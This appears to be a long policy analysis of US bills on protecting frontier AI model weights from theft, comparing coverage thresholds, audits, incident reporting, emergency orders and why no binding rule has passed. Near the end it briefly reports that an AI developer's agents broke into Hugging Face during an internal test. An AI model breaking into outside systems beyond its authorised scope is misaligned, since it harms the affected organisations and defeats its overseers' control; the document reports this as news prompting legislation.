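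Only the very large developers would have to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess their plans and practices and judge whether their protections were adequate. The test is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weapons capability counts towards that risk because the more a model could help someone make a weapon, the more harm its theft could cause.

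But comparing total benefits with total risk could excuse poor security at a valuable model's developer. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals it and uses it in an attack costing $500 billion. The expected loss is:

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion a year.

The benefits are ten times as large, so the model passes. If the company could halve the chance of such an attack by spending $100 million a year on security, it would prevent $2.5 billion a year in expected losses, but the bill's test would not require it to do so. These figures are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence, which makes the assessor's job even harder.

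If the assessor found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about it. The assessor would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether those actions were adequate, and the developer would report the outcome to the Under Secretary. The bill would penalise a developer for failing to respond but has no express penalty for failing to fix the weakness. The Under Secretary might be able to fill this gap, because the rules on verification must address "circumstances mandating corrective action".

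Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this form of verification, welcomed the bill but asked for more tools to make companies close gaps early, not just when a catastrophe is imminent. Its request points to the main weakness in enforcement, which is that the government might have no clear power to order an improvement even if an assessor reported that a company's weights were poorly protected.

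These assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have at least a year after the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. Even if that licence were issued on the same day as the rules, developers would not have to hire an assessor until about 18 months after enactment.

### The power to stop a model

Developers would not need permission to release a model. But the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use on finding that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work as follows:

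1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
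4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding each time.

If the developer and the Secretary both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. A federal court in Washington could review the final order but could block the provisional one only on constitutional claims. Anyone bound by an order who violated it could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per day for each violation. A wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

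An order could depend on whether specified security measures are in place. For example, the Secretary could forbid a company from running a model unless it kept the weights on an isolated network. This power is the bill's most direct way to impose a particular protection, and it applies to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a plan.

How often the Secretary could issue emergency orders depends on the word "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that covers a risk that exists now even if no disaster is about to happen, so a model with serious weapons capability and poor security might qualify at any time. A court could well read the power more narrowly, since the bill calls these emergency orders.

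The bill also leaves a gap for models that a company has stopped using. The definition of catastrophic risk includes storage, but the order can restrict only development, deployment or internal use. If a company shelved a dangerous model and left the weights on a poorly guarded server, the Secretary would have no clear power to make the company move or delete them.

### If someone copies the weights

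Suppose the bill is fully in force, and at 9 a.m. on a Monday a very large developer finds good evidence that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. The model has expert knowledge of viruses.

The theft is a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt, because that term includes unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the June draft with state laws, notes that the draft also required no actual harm. The draft would have given the developer 15 days to report, as California's law does, while New York's and Illinois's laws allow 72 hours.

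The July bill would require a developer to report a qualifying incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The clock starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident occurred, so it cannot wait to finish investigating. The report must include the incident's date, why it qualifies and whether it is associated with internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation, and should, because the bill does not expressly require the developer to report what a stolen model can do or who may have taken it. State attorneys general who have opted in would also receive the report.

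If the theft poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction within 24 hours of discovering it, which in this example means by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Theft of a model with weapons knowledge might not meet this test by itself, because making a weapon takes time. A message from the thief threatening an attack would make the case for imminent risk much stronger.

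The maximum penalty for a late report is $1 million per day, so a report ten days late could cost the developer $10 million. The US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could sue to collect it. The developer would face no penalty for the theft itself, and it might owe nothing if it had followed a plan that met the minimum requirements. But if it had promised in its plan to limit how fast data could leave the servers, but switched off that limit for 200 days, it could owe up to $200 million.

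A developer that does not notice a theft cannot report it, so a company with poor monitoring could have a cleaner record than a vigilant one. The bill partly addresses this by requiring large developers to explain in their plans how they identify incidents, but smaller frontier developers do not have to. The reporting system is open to the public, so an employee could report a theft that the company had concealed, but the July bill omits the draft's protection against retaliation.

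The duty to report also does not cover every way outsiders can gain a model's abilities. It would probably not apply to distillation, which leaves the weights untouched, or to someone who uses a restricted model through another person's access, as an unauthorised group reportedly did with Mythos Preview.

After the report, the Under Secretary could require a new assessment of the developer. The assessor would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours of determining that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order could then stop the developer from using its own copy of the model, which might help if the intruder still had access to the network. The order would not cover the stolen copy, because orders bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them.

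Warnings to others would depend largely on the Under Secretary. The bill does not require the developer to tell the NSA, CISA or other AI companies, which the same intruder might also be attacking. The Under Secretary must limit access to the report to staff with a specific need to know. That protects the victim's secrets, but the bill should also include a way to warn other likely targets quickly. Congress would receive only anonymised, combined information about incidents, once a year.

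### A developer's plan or a federal standard

There is a good case for letting developers write their own plans. Fathom argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law, so Congress should not fix one testing method in statute. Similarly, the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about which security measures would stop state attackers, so a detailed federal rule could force every company to spend money on the wrong defences. A developer also knows where its weights are and who needs access to them.

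Plans are also easier to agree on. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, sees support for disclosure, transparency and outside audits among large AI developers and safety advocates. States have taken a similar approach. California, New York and Illinois require published frameworks, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, has proposed that companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

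Enforcing a company's promises gives it a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to defences against foreign intelligence services and falls short could owe $1 million a day, while a rival that commits to much weaker defences and maintains them owes nothing and may move faster in its research. Competition could push plans down towards the federal minimum, so a weak minimum would leave much of the original problem in place.

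A fixed federal standard would prevent this by setting the same level for everyone. S. 5616 would have had CISA write one, and Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would have NIST write safety standards. A company would know before a theft what it had to do, and an inspector could check whether it had done it. A fixed standard would also do more to "provide developers with clear rules of the road", which is what Obernolte promises the FRONTIER Act will do (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Ripon Advance, 2026).

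This approach can be slow and rigid. S. 5616, for example, set no deadline for CISA to write its standard. Once a standard exists, companies may do no more than it requires, even after attackers have changed their methods.

It would probably be better for the government to specify which attackers a developer must be able to stop and let the developer choose how. The standard would be higher for models that can help with weapons, and each developer would explain how it meets the standard. The Under Secretary could try this through the July bill's minimum requirements. Compliance would still be hard to verify, because specialists are only beginning to develop methods for auditing AI companies' security. But the government, rather than each company, would decide how much protection model weights need.

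### Trahan's revision and the bill's status

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released an outline of a revised bill, but not the full text. The main published change concerns preemption. The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

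The July bill expressly bars states from imposing new duties to report the theft of model weights, but under the revision, a state could presumably require a report within 24 hours instead of 72. A state law that directly required companies to protect their weights might survive even under the July bill, because it would not concern disclosure, audits or reporting.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and impose disclosure and audit duties on developers for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build new models with few people involved. The expanded reporting could cover attempted thefts or the misuse of accounts, depending on the bill's text. Politico also reported that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

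The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee sharing jurisdiction, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September Obernolte said that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill could be part of a package ready for a floor vote in December. In early December the bill was still in committee, and Trahan had not published the text of her revision. If the House does not act before 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in a chamber with a Democratic majority, where Trahan will need Obernolte's support less.

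## One model under each proposal

In a hypothetical case, an American company with $800 million in yearly revenue has finished training a general-purpose AI model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The model matches human experts in virology. The company hasn't released it and keeps the weights on its own servers.

The table applies six texts to this company: S. 5616, the 2024 bill from Romney and his colleagues; the ENFORCE Act, the 2024 export-control bill; H.R. 3919, the original bill for an NSA playbook; section 6601, the version of that plan in force since December 2025, from U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025); S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill; and H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. For the five bills, the answers assume Congress had enacted each text as introduced and agencies had issued the standards it calls for.

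| Text | Does it cover the model now? | Must the company protect the weights? | Does anyone check? | What follows a theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Unclear, because nobody outside the company can use the model | If covered, yes, to CISA's standards | The company reports to a Commerce office, which may verify | No duty to report; fines only for breaking the standards |
| ENFORCE Act | Probably, from the day of enactment | No, unless an export licence requires it | Only under a licence | No duty to report |
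| H.R. 3919 | Only if the NSA Director determines that its theft would pose a grave threat | No, the playbook is advice | No | No duty to report |
| Section 6601 | It has no test; the guidance concerns advanced AI in general | No, the guidance is advice | No | No duty to report |
| S. 2938 | Yes | No, and it must give the Energy Department a copy on request | The department tests the model, not the company's security | No duty to report |
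| H.R. 9925 | Yes | Only if it spent at least $1 billion on AI in 36 months; then to its own plan, which must meet federal minimums | If so, an auditor checks yearly that it follows the plan | A report to Commerce within 72 hours |

On these facts, none of the six texts clearly requires the company to protect its weights. S. 5616 has the strongest security duty, but its condition about American users makes it unclear whether the bill covers an unreleased model.

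Under the FRONTIER Act, whether the company needs a security plan depends on how much it spends on AI development, because its revenue over 36 months, $2.4 billion, is enough for the middle tier but not the top one. It would need a plan if it spent $1.2 billion in those years but not if it spent $900 million, even though the model's virology skill and the servers would be the same.

A company that newly crosses the threshold would also have 90 days to write its plan. Once it qualified, it would have to send Commerce a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, so the government could learn about the virology skill before any release. If the company were below the threshold, it would not have to send these summaries, and Commerce might not learn of the model until someone stole it.

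The sponsors' June draft would have covered the company on revenue alone and, as Broadband Breakfast reported, required a licensed audit every six months.

The FRONTIER Act would set obligations mostly by compute, revenue and spending, although Saxena wrote that it "would set obligations according to what a system can do". In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte described the bill more accurately as focusing on "the largest developers and most advanced models".

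S. 2938 plainly covers the model. The company could face a daily fine for refusing to hand over the weights, even if it never released the model, but it would not face a fine for protecting the weights poorly.

The two capability tests might also lead to different conclusions about the same model. Under H.R. 3919, matching human experts in biological matters is an example of a critical capability, so the company's results in virology would be strong evidence for coverage. Under the ENFORCE Act, the test is whether the model substantially lowers the barrier to making or using a weapon. The company could argue that expert-level answers to virology questions don't show this, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues somewhat supports this argument, at least for novices using older models. The argument is weaker for expert users, and the bill's wording on systems that officials can "reasonably"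 expect to have the capability also makes it harder to sustain.

### The same skill with less compute

Suppose the company reached the same virology skill with 5 × 10^25 operations, a sixth of the original amount. S. 5616, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would no longer cover the model, because all three require more than 10^26. The duty to report a theft would no longer apply either. The results under the ENFORCE Act, H.R. 3919 and section 6601 would not change.

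The three bills that would no longer apply would all impose duties directly on the company. The texts that would still apply offer advice or give the president a power he could choose not to use. No text in the table both covers a model because of its weapons capability and requires the developer to secure it.

This is a plausible change to the case. At MIRI's estimated rate of one halving every eight months, a sixfold saving takes:

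8 × log₂(6) ≈ 20.7 months.

A rival would need to wait only about 13 months to match the original model with 10^26 operations, a third as many as the original used. Those figures are for general ability, and a developer that concentrated on biology might match the original in that field sooner by choosing better data or by training a small model on a larger one's answers.

No agency could respond by lowering the threshold, because all three compute-based bills leave that to Congress. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but it allows the thresholds only to be raised. An Under Secretary convinced that the smaller model was dangerous could publish that view but could not bring the model under the act.

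The FRONTIER Act can cover smaller models in one way. If the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order against a large model, the order would normally extend to versions made by pruning or compressing it. It would also extend to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. The restrictions would therefore apply to the company's 5 × 10^25 model if the company made it in one of these ways after receiving such an order. They would not apply if the company had trained the small model independently, even if the two models were equally good at virology.

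Suppose instead that the original model kept its 3 × 10^26 operations but knew almost nothing about biology and was no better than other software at finding security flaws. The three compute-based bills would apply as before. The ENFORCE Act and H.R. 3919 probably would not, unless the model had some other dangerous ability.

### Selling access

If the company starts selling access to the original model over the internet but keeps the weights on its servers, little changes for a thief, since the file is in the same place and has the same abilities. But release adds new ways to break in, because the company has to connect the machines running the model to a public service.

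The outcome changes most under S. 5616, which would clearly cover the model now that American users can reach it. The company would have to follow CISA's standards, but the model's virology skill would matter only in the evaluation and review before release.

S. 2938 already covered the model. Selling access counts as deployment, which the bill would ban unless the company cooperated with the Energy Department's testing. Cooperating would be enough, whatever the results.

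The FRONTIER Act's security duty would not change. The company would have to publish a transparency report by the time of release, giving the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and the results of the company's catastrophic risk assessments. But the report would only have to include assessments made under the company's own framework, and a developer below the $1 billion spending line needs no framework. Such a developer could publish a complete report without having assessed the virology risk.

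If the company first sold the model confidentially to a few customers for security reasons, it could delay publication as long as it sent the report to Commerce.

The bills also differ on when a release begins. Suppose the company lets ten university virologists test the model remotely before it goes on sale. S. 5616 and S. 2938 define deployment as providing access outside the developer's custody, which seems to include access for those ten people. Under S. 5616, the company might therefore have to complete the official evaluation before outside experts could help it find out what the model can do. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by excluding access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model.

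Selling access to the model would not trigger a licence requirement for exporting weights under the ENFORCE Act, because the weights file would not move. H.R. 3919 would become more relevant, because customers could now try distillation, which the bill's definition of theft covers and section 6601 may not.

### Publishing the weights

If the company instead posts the weights online, anyone can copy them without stealing them. The question is then whether the government could have stopped the company from posting them.

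S. 5616 treats open release as deployment, so Commerce could prohibit it after a review. The bill does not exempt published weights from its security duty, so a company that had lawfully posted its model would apparently still have to follow standards for safeguarding it, unless CISA wrote an exemption.

The FRONTIER Act handles the publication of weights better, because its security duty applies only to "nonpublic" weights. Publishing the weights of a model already on sale would count as a substantial modification, so it would require a new transparency report but not permission. The Secretary could block publication only with an emergency order based on an imminent catastrophic risk. S. 2938 would treat publication the same way as a sale.

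The ENFORCE Act would let the president require a licence because of the model's weapons capability, which he could use to keep the weights offline. The law on the president's emergency economic powers generally protects exports of information and informational materials, except for items controlled under a 1979 export statute. A short final section of the bill would replace that outdated reference with a reference to the provision containing the new licensing power. This could weaken a developer's argument that published weights are protected information, though the drafters may have meant only to tidy up the law.

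The ENFORCE Act and the FRONTIER Act could conflict if Congress enacted both. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders as the "exclusive means" of restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An export licence imposed on the original model for that reason might be unenforceable, though one based on ordinary foreign policy grounds would probably survive. The president would have more freedom to use export controls against the smaller model than against the original, because the smaller one is not a frontier model under the FRONTIER Act.

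Neither H.R. 3919 nor section 6601 could prevent the company from publishing the weights, and their provisions on theft would be of no use once the weights were public. Of the six texts, only the ENFORCE Act could stop the company from publishing the 5 × 10^25 version, and only if the president chose to act in time.

### Why not simply test for the dangerous skill?

A capability test would match security requirements to the danger, covering the small virology model but not the large one without biology knowledge. However, someone has to run the test, and the developer has most of the information. Neither the ENFORCE Act nor H.R. 3919 requires developers to evaluate their models or tell the government about unreleased ones. If a bad result also brought expensive security duties, developers would have a reason not to test thoroughly.

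Testing also takes time, during which the weights already exist. Suppose the company trained the original model in a data centre just large enough to report under S. 5616, running at 40% of its theoretical speed. Training would take:

3 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 7.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 87 days.

An eight-week human trial like that of Hong and colleagues, started the next day, would bring the total to about 143 days. A security duty that depended on the result would not apply during that time. The company could shorten the gap by testing partly trained versions, which are also less useful to a thief. It could also use quicker automated tests, though these provide less evidence about practical laboratory work.

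A compute test avoids the delay because the company knows roughly how many operations it will use before it starts training. It can prepare secure servers first, and an inspector can check the total later without knowing any virology. However, the test covers harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones, and it will miss more of them as training becomes more efficient. Cutting the threshold to 10^25 would cover the 5 × 10^25 model. But at MIRI's rate, a tenfold cut offsets only about 27 months of progress (8 × log₂ 10), and it would also cover more developers, some of them much smaller.

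The two tests could work in sequence. Developers of models above a fairly low compute threshold would have to test them for weapons skills and keep the weights reasonably secure until they had the results. The results would then determine whether a model needed protection against a foreign intelligence service or something less. S. 5616 already follows this order for release, using compute to select which models to test and capability to select which to prohibit. Its drafters could have done the same for security.

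A threshold would still miss some models. The ENFORCE Act's rule on reasonable expectation could help. If tests had found dangerous capabilities in the original model, officials could treat the smaller one as covered without another eight-week trial. They would need to compare the two models on virology, because a model can be mediocre overall and still very good at one dangerous subject. They would also need to know that the smaller model existed, so a law of this kind would have to require reports of some models below the threshold, perhaps those trained mainly on biological data.

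## Why no binding requirement has passed

Neither the House nor the Senate has voted on whether to require developers to secure AI models that could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. Every bill that could have led to such a requirement stalled before it reached the floor, so no roll call shows who opposed these bills, and no member had to explain a vote against them. The evidence on why they failed comes from committee action, public statements by officials and companies, and the outcomes of other AI measures that got further.

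### Where each bill stopped

| Bill | Introduced | Committee | Committee action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE Act | 8 May 2024 | House Foreign Affairs | Approved, 43–3 | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| S. 5616 (review office) | 19 December 2024 | Senate Commerce | None | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| H.R. 3919 (NSA playbook) | 11 June 2025 | House Intelligence | None on the bill itself | Revised version enacted in the defense bill |
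| S. 2938 (Energy Department testing) | 29 September 2025 | Senate Commerce | None confirmed | Pending |
| H.R. 9925 (FRONTIER Act) | 23 July 2026 | House Energy and Commerce; House Science | None | Pending |
| H.R. 9917 (AI Kill Switch Act) | 23 July 2026 | House Homeland Security | None reported | Pending |

Of the bills that could bind companies, only the ENFORCE Act won a committee vote, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It is slightly unclear whether S. 2938 had a hearing. One tracker lists hearings in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, but the Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and other trackers show no hearings.

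Committees can move quickly on AI bills. The House Science Committee approved a bill for a federal AI research and evaluation center on 25 June 2026, a week after its introduction, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). In July it also approved 11 bills containing most of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. But Saxena reports that none of those 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Representative Liccardo said he hadn't yet seen "a serious AI bill" get there. If research and education bills wait that long, the lack of a floor vote on a stricter bill is weak evidence that members particularly oppose it.

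The lack of even a hearing is more telling, because a committee's chair largely decides which bills get one. S. 5616 and S. 2938 both went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In a paper published after Trump returned to office, the committee called for removing barriers to AI adoption and preventing "needless state over-regulation". That suggests its leaders had little interest in a mandatory testing programme, but the paper isn't about S. 2938, and they don't appear to have said publicly why they didn't give the bill a hearing.

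### How much timing explains

Timing alone explains why S. 5616 didn't pass in 2024. Its sponsors introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, when Romney was about to retire.

Reed, Moran, King and Hassan all stayed in the Senate, and any of them could have reintroduced the bill in January 2025, but none appears to have done so. They may have lacked a leader after Romney left, or judged that a regulator with power to block releases had no chance under the new president and a Republican Senate. Neither explanation has documentary support.

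The other bills had more time. The ENFORCE Act left committee with more than seven months remaining in that Congress, and S. 2938 will have had 15 months when the current Congress ends. Lack of time is a better explanation for the FRONTIER Act than for the other two, because its sponsors introduced it in late July of an election year, with only a few working weeks left before the campaign.

### The White House position

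The two 2024 bills lapsed while Biden was still president, so opposition from the Trump administration could not have stopped them. Trump's election may still have discouraged anyone from reviving S. 5616.

The Trump administration began by removing existing federal rules. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department announced in May that it would drop the export controls on model weights. In December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money.

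Two months later the administration intervened against a Utah bill that resembled the later FRONTIER Act. Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have covered developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations and required the largest to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This is the clearest case of the White House helping stop a frontier-model bill, but the administration may have objected mainly to a state writing the rules.

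The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) recommends that Congress "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and rely instead on existing regulators and industry-led standards. The review office in S. 5616 would plainly conflict with this recommendation. It is less clear whether the FRONTIER Act would, because it would give rulemaking power to a new official inside an existing department.

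One recommendation in the document addresses frontier risks. It says Congress should ensure that national security agencies have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models, and that they plan for potential concerns in consultation with developers. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown's CSET, notes that these risks are not a major focus and that this fits the administration's earlier positions. The NSA guidance already roughly meets the recommendation, and a mandatory security standard would go well beyond what the document recommends.

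The administration did consider mandatory licensing in 2026, but it chose voluntary testing for cyber capabilities. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that is also voluntary. As NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it, each company would:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
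- have an internal team check that these controls work
- hire an external auditor to assess them
- give an independent board committee the job of receiving reports and seeing that the company fixes problems

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) likewise describes a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement carries no penalties and doesn't settle who picks the auditors or what standards they apply. None of its four measures expressly requires companies to protect model weights from theft, though an auditor might check this as part of cybersecurity.

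*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance used the event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord acknowledges that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so the administration has not ruled out a statute.

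The White House's preference for voluntary measures is well documented. It is reasonable to infer that this preference held back the bills in Congress, because Republican committee chairs had little reason to spend time on a bill that their own president might veto. However, there is no public record of a veto threat against S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption means a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Many technology companies want it for AI because states have been legislating faster than Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget balance by about $600 billion through 2035, almost all of it through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes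 that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

Republicans in Congress first tried to preempt state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium in their 2025 tax and spending bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Preemption had more support than that vote suggests. The senators were voting on one long freeze, and Trump and leading congressional Republicans still backed preemption five months later, when its supporters tried to add it to the annual defense bill. According to MeriTalk, that attempt met strong opposition in both parties. Negotiators left preemption out of the bill, the same act that included the NSA guidance.

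Trump's December order followed within days. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from governors and lawmakers of both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said that an executive order can't block state laws. Supporters of preemption therefore still needed Congress. A separate House bill for a temporary moratorium had gone to 12 committees and remained there, according to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*, citing the Washington Post, reports that in March 2026 the White House and House Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills.

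The dispute over state AI regulation had little to do with weapons until sponsors put both subjects in one bill. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. In return, the largest developers would have to write safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits. Those requirements would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

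Labour unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, a Republican, sent a letter opposing the freeze. They warned that technology companies would use it in court against other state measures. The draft also contained the federal duties for frontier developers, though their complaint wasn't about those duties.

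A less sweeping form of preemption would set a federal floor of minimum standards and let states adopt stronger ones. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as an example. Trahan moved to a floor in her November outline of the FRONTIER Act. Representative Ted Lieu of California, newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, has also said he would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards. But a floor gives companies much less of what they want from preemption, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

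Congress could require developers to secure their model weights without preempting state AI laws. Sponsors have combined the two because many companies and Republicans want preemption more than anything else in an AI bill, so including it can win support for new duties. It also loses support among Democrats and state officials. The dispute over preemption is the best-documented obstacle to the FRONTIER Act, although no committee leader has publicly given it as the reason the bill hasn't had a hearing. It can't explain why the 2024 bills failed, because they predate the dispute.

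In March 2026, when S. 2938 had been in committee for almost six months, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a cosponsor and included its testing programme in a similar package, a draft of nearly 300 pages that would preempt some state laws. A summary from her office puts the programme in Title VI, after sections on children's safety and chatbots. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) reports that the draft would also make developers liable for a wide range of injuries. According to National Law Review, it would require frontier developers to adopt catastrophic risk protocols and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security.

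Each subject added to the legislation brought its own opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticizes both the draft's copyright rules and its instruction, taken from S. 2938, that the Energy Department study nationalisation. The think tank had supported the ENFORCE Act, so it did not oppose federal power over frontier models in general.

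### What the companies wanted

Industry lobbying may explain why some bills failed, but the evidence is thin. Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 3919* (2025), a tracking page, shows no company lobbying on the NSA playbook as of October 2025, though the site warns that disclosures arrive late and its data may be incomplete. American lobbying reports also name the bills a company lobbied on without stating which side it took.

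In March 2026, Patrick Coyle thought Blackburn's support might be enough to get S. 2938 considered, since she chairs a subcommittee of Senate Commerce, but that the AI industry's opposition could still stop it (Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026)). His forecast doesn't establish what happened in the committee. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition to the June draft from industry groups, civil society and labour.

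OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Amodei have both pushed for federal guardrails, and Amodei has asked for legislation on security risks before training. This suggests that frontier developers have not uniformly blocked regulation, but either company could still oppose most specific proposals, including a strict security standard. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, and it was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the FRONTIER Act.

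The best-documented lobbying against an AI provision in Congress targeted the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have made American chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling abroad. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana tried to pass it through the defense bill. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got it removed. Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. No comparable account exists for any of the bills on model security. Companies may have had no need to lobby hard against bills that were not moving.

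### Doubt about the danger

Some of the public debate was about whether AI adds much to the danger of weapons. Murdick questioned this most directly, at the 2023 Senate hearing, and the NTIA's 2024 advice against restricting open weights also rested on a lack of evidence. The 2026 critics of government approval mostly argued instead that licensing would be slow and would not make models safe.

Few if any of the elected officials who opposed or ignored the bills seem to have said the weapons risk was too small to act on. The White House has instead cited competition with China and the burden of conflicting state laws. Its September accord lists biosecurity and chemical threats as things companies should monitor, which suggests the signatories consider those threats real.

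Private doubt could still have mattered, since an unconvinced committee chair can block a bill simply by leaving it off the agenda. The laboratory trial with novices and the lack of any publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights gave sceptics some justification. A senator could also accept that theft would be disastrous and still give priority to problems constituents were already complaining about.

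### What the NSA guidance can prove

Unlike the failed bills, the NSA guidance placed no duty on any company, authorised no spending, had sponsors on the House Intelligence Committee and was included in the annual defense bill. Any of these differences could explain why it passed, but one case isn't enough to tell which did.

Other measures that members tried to put into the defense bill help to narrow it down.

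| Measure | Whom it would bind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NSA guidance, 2025 | No company | Enacted, without the weapons test |
| Limits on US investment in Chinese technology, 2025 | American investors | Enacted |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Chipmakers | Left out |
| Preemption of state AI laws, 2025 | States | Left out |
| Three chip-export bills, 2026 | Makers of chips and chipmaking equipment | Congressional leaders agreed to include them |

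Congress can use the defense bill to pass binding rules on private business, as it did with the investment limits, which were in the same act as the guidance. But trying to attach a measure to the bill does not guarantee that it will overcome opposition. Supporters of preemption and the GAIN AI Act tried this and failed, even though the president supported preemption.

All the binding measures in the table that got into the bill were about China. The NSA playbook's sponsors also presented it as a defence against Chinese theft. Members seem to find it easier to agree on keeping technology from a rival than on supervising American companies. A duty to protect model weights could be described either way, since it would keep models from China by regulating American firms. Nobody has yet tested whether the China argument would be enough to get a security duty with penalties passed.

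Congress removed the weapons test before passing the guidance provision, so the guidance is not a partial success for weapons-based rules. It is good evidence only that Congress will ask an intelligence agency to advise developers on preventing theft.

### The Hugging Face breach and the AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Two days later Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* presents the bill as a response to the attack and quotes Trahan saying Congress was "struggling to keep up".

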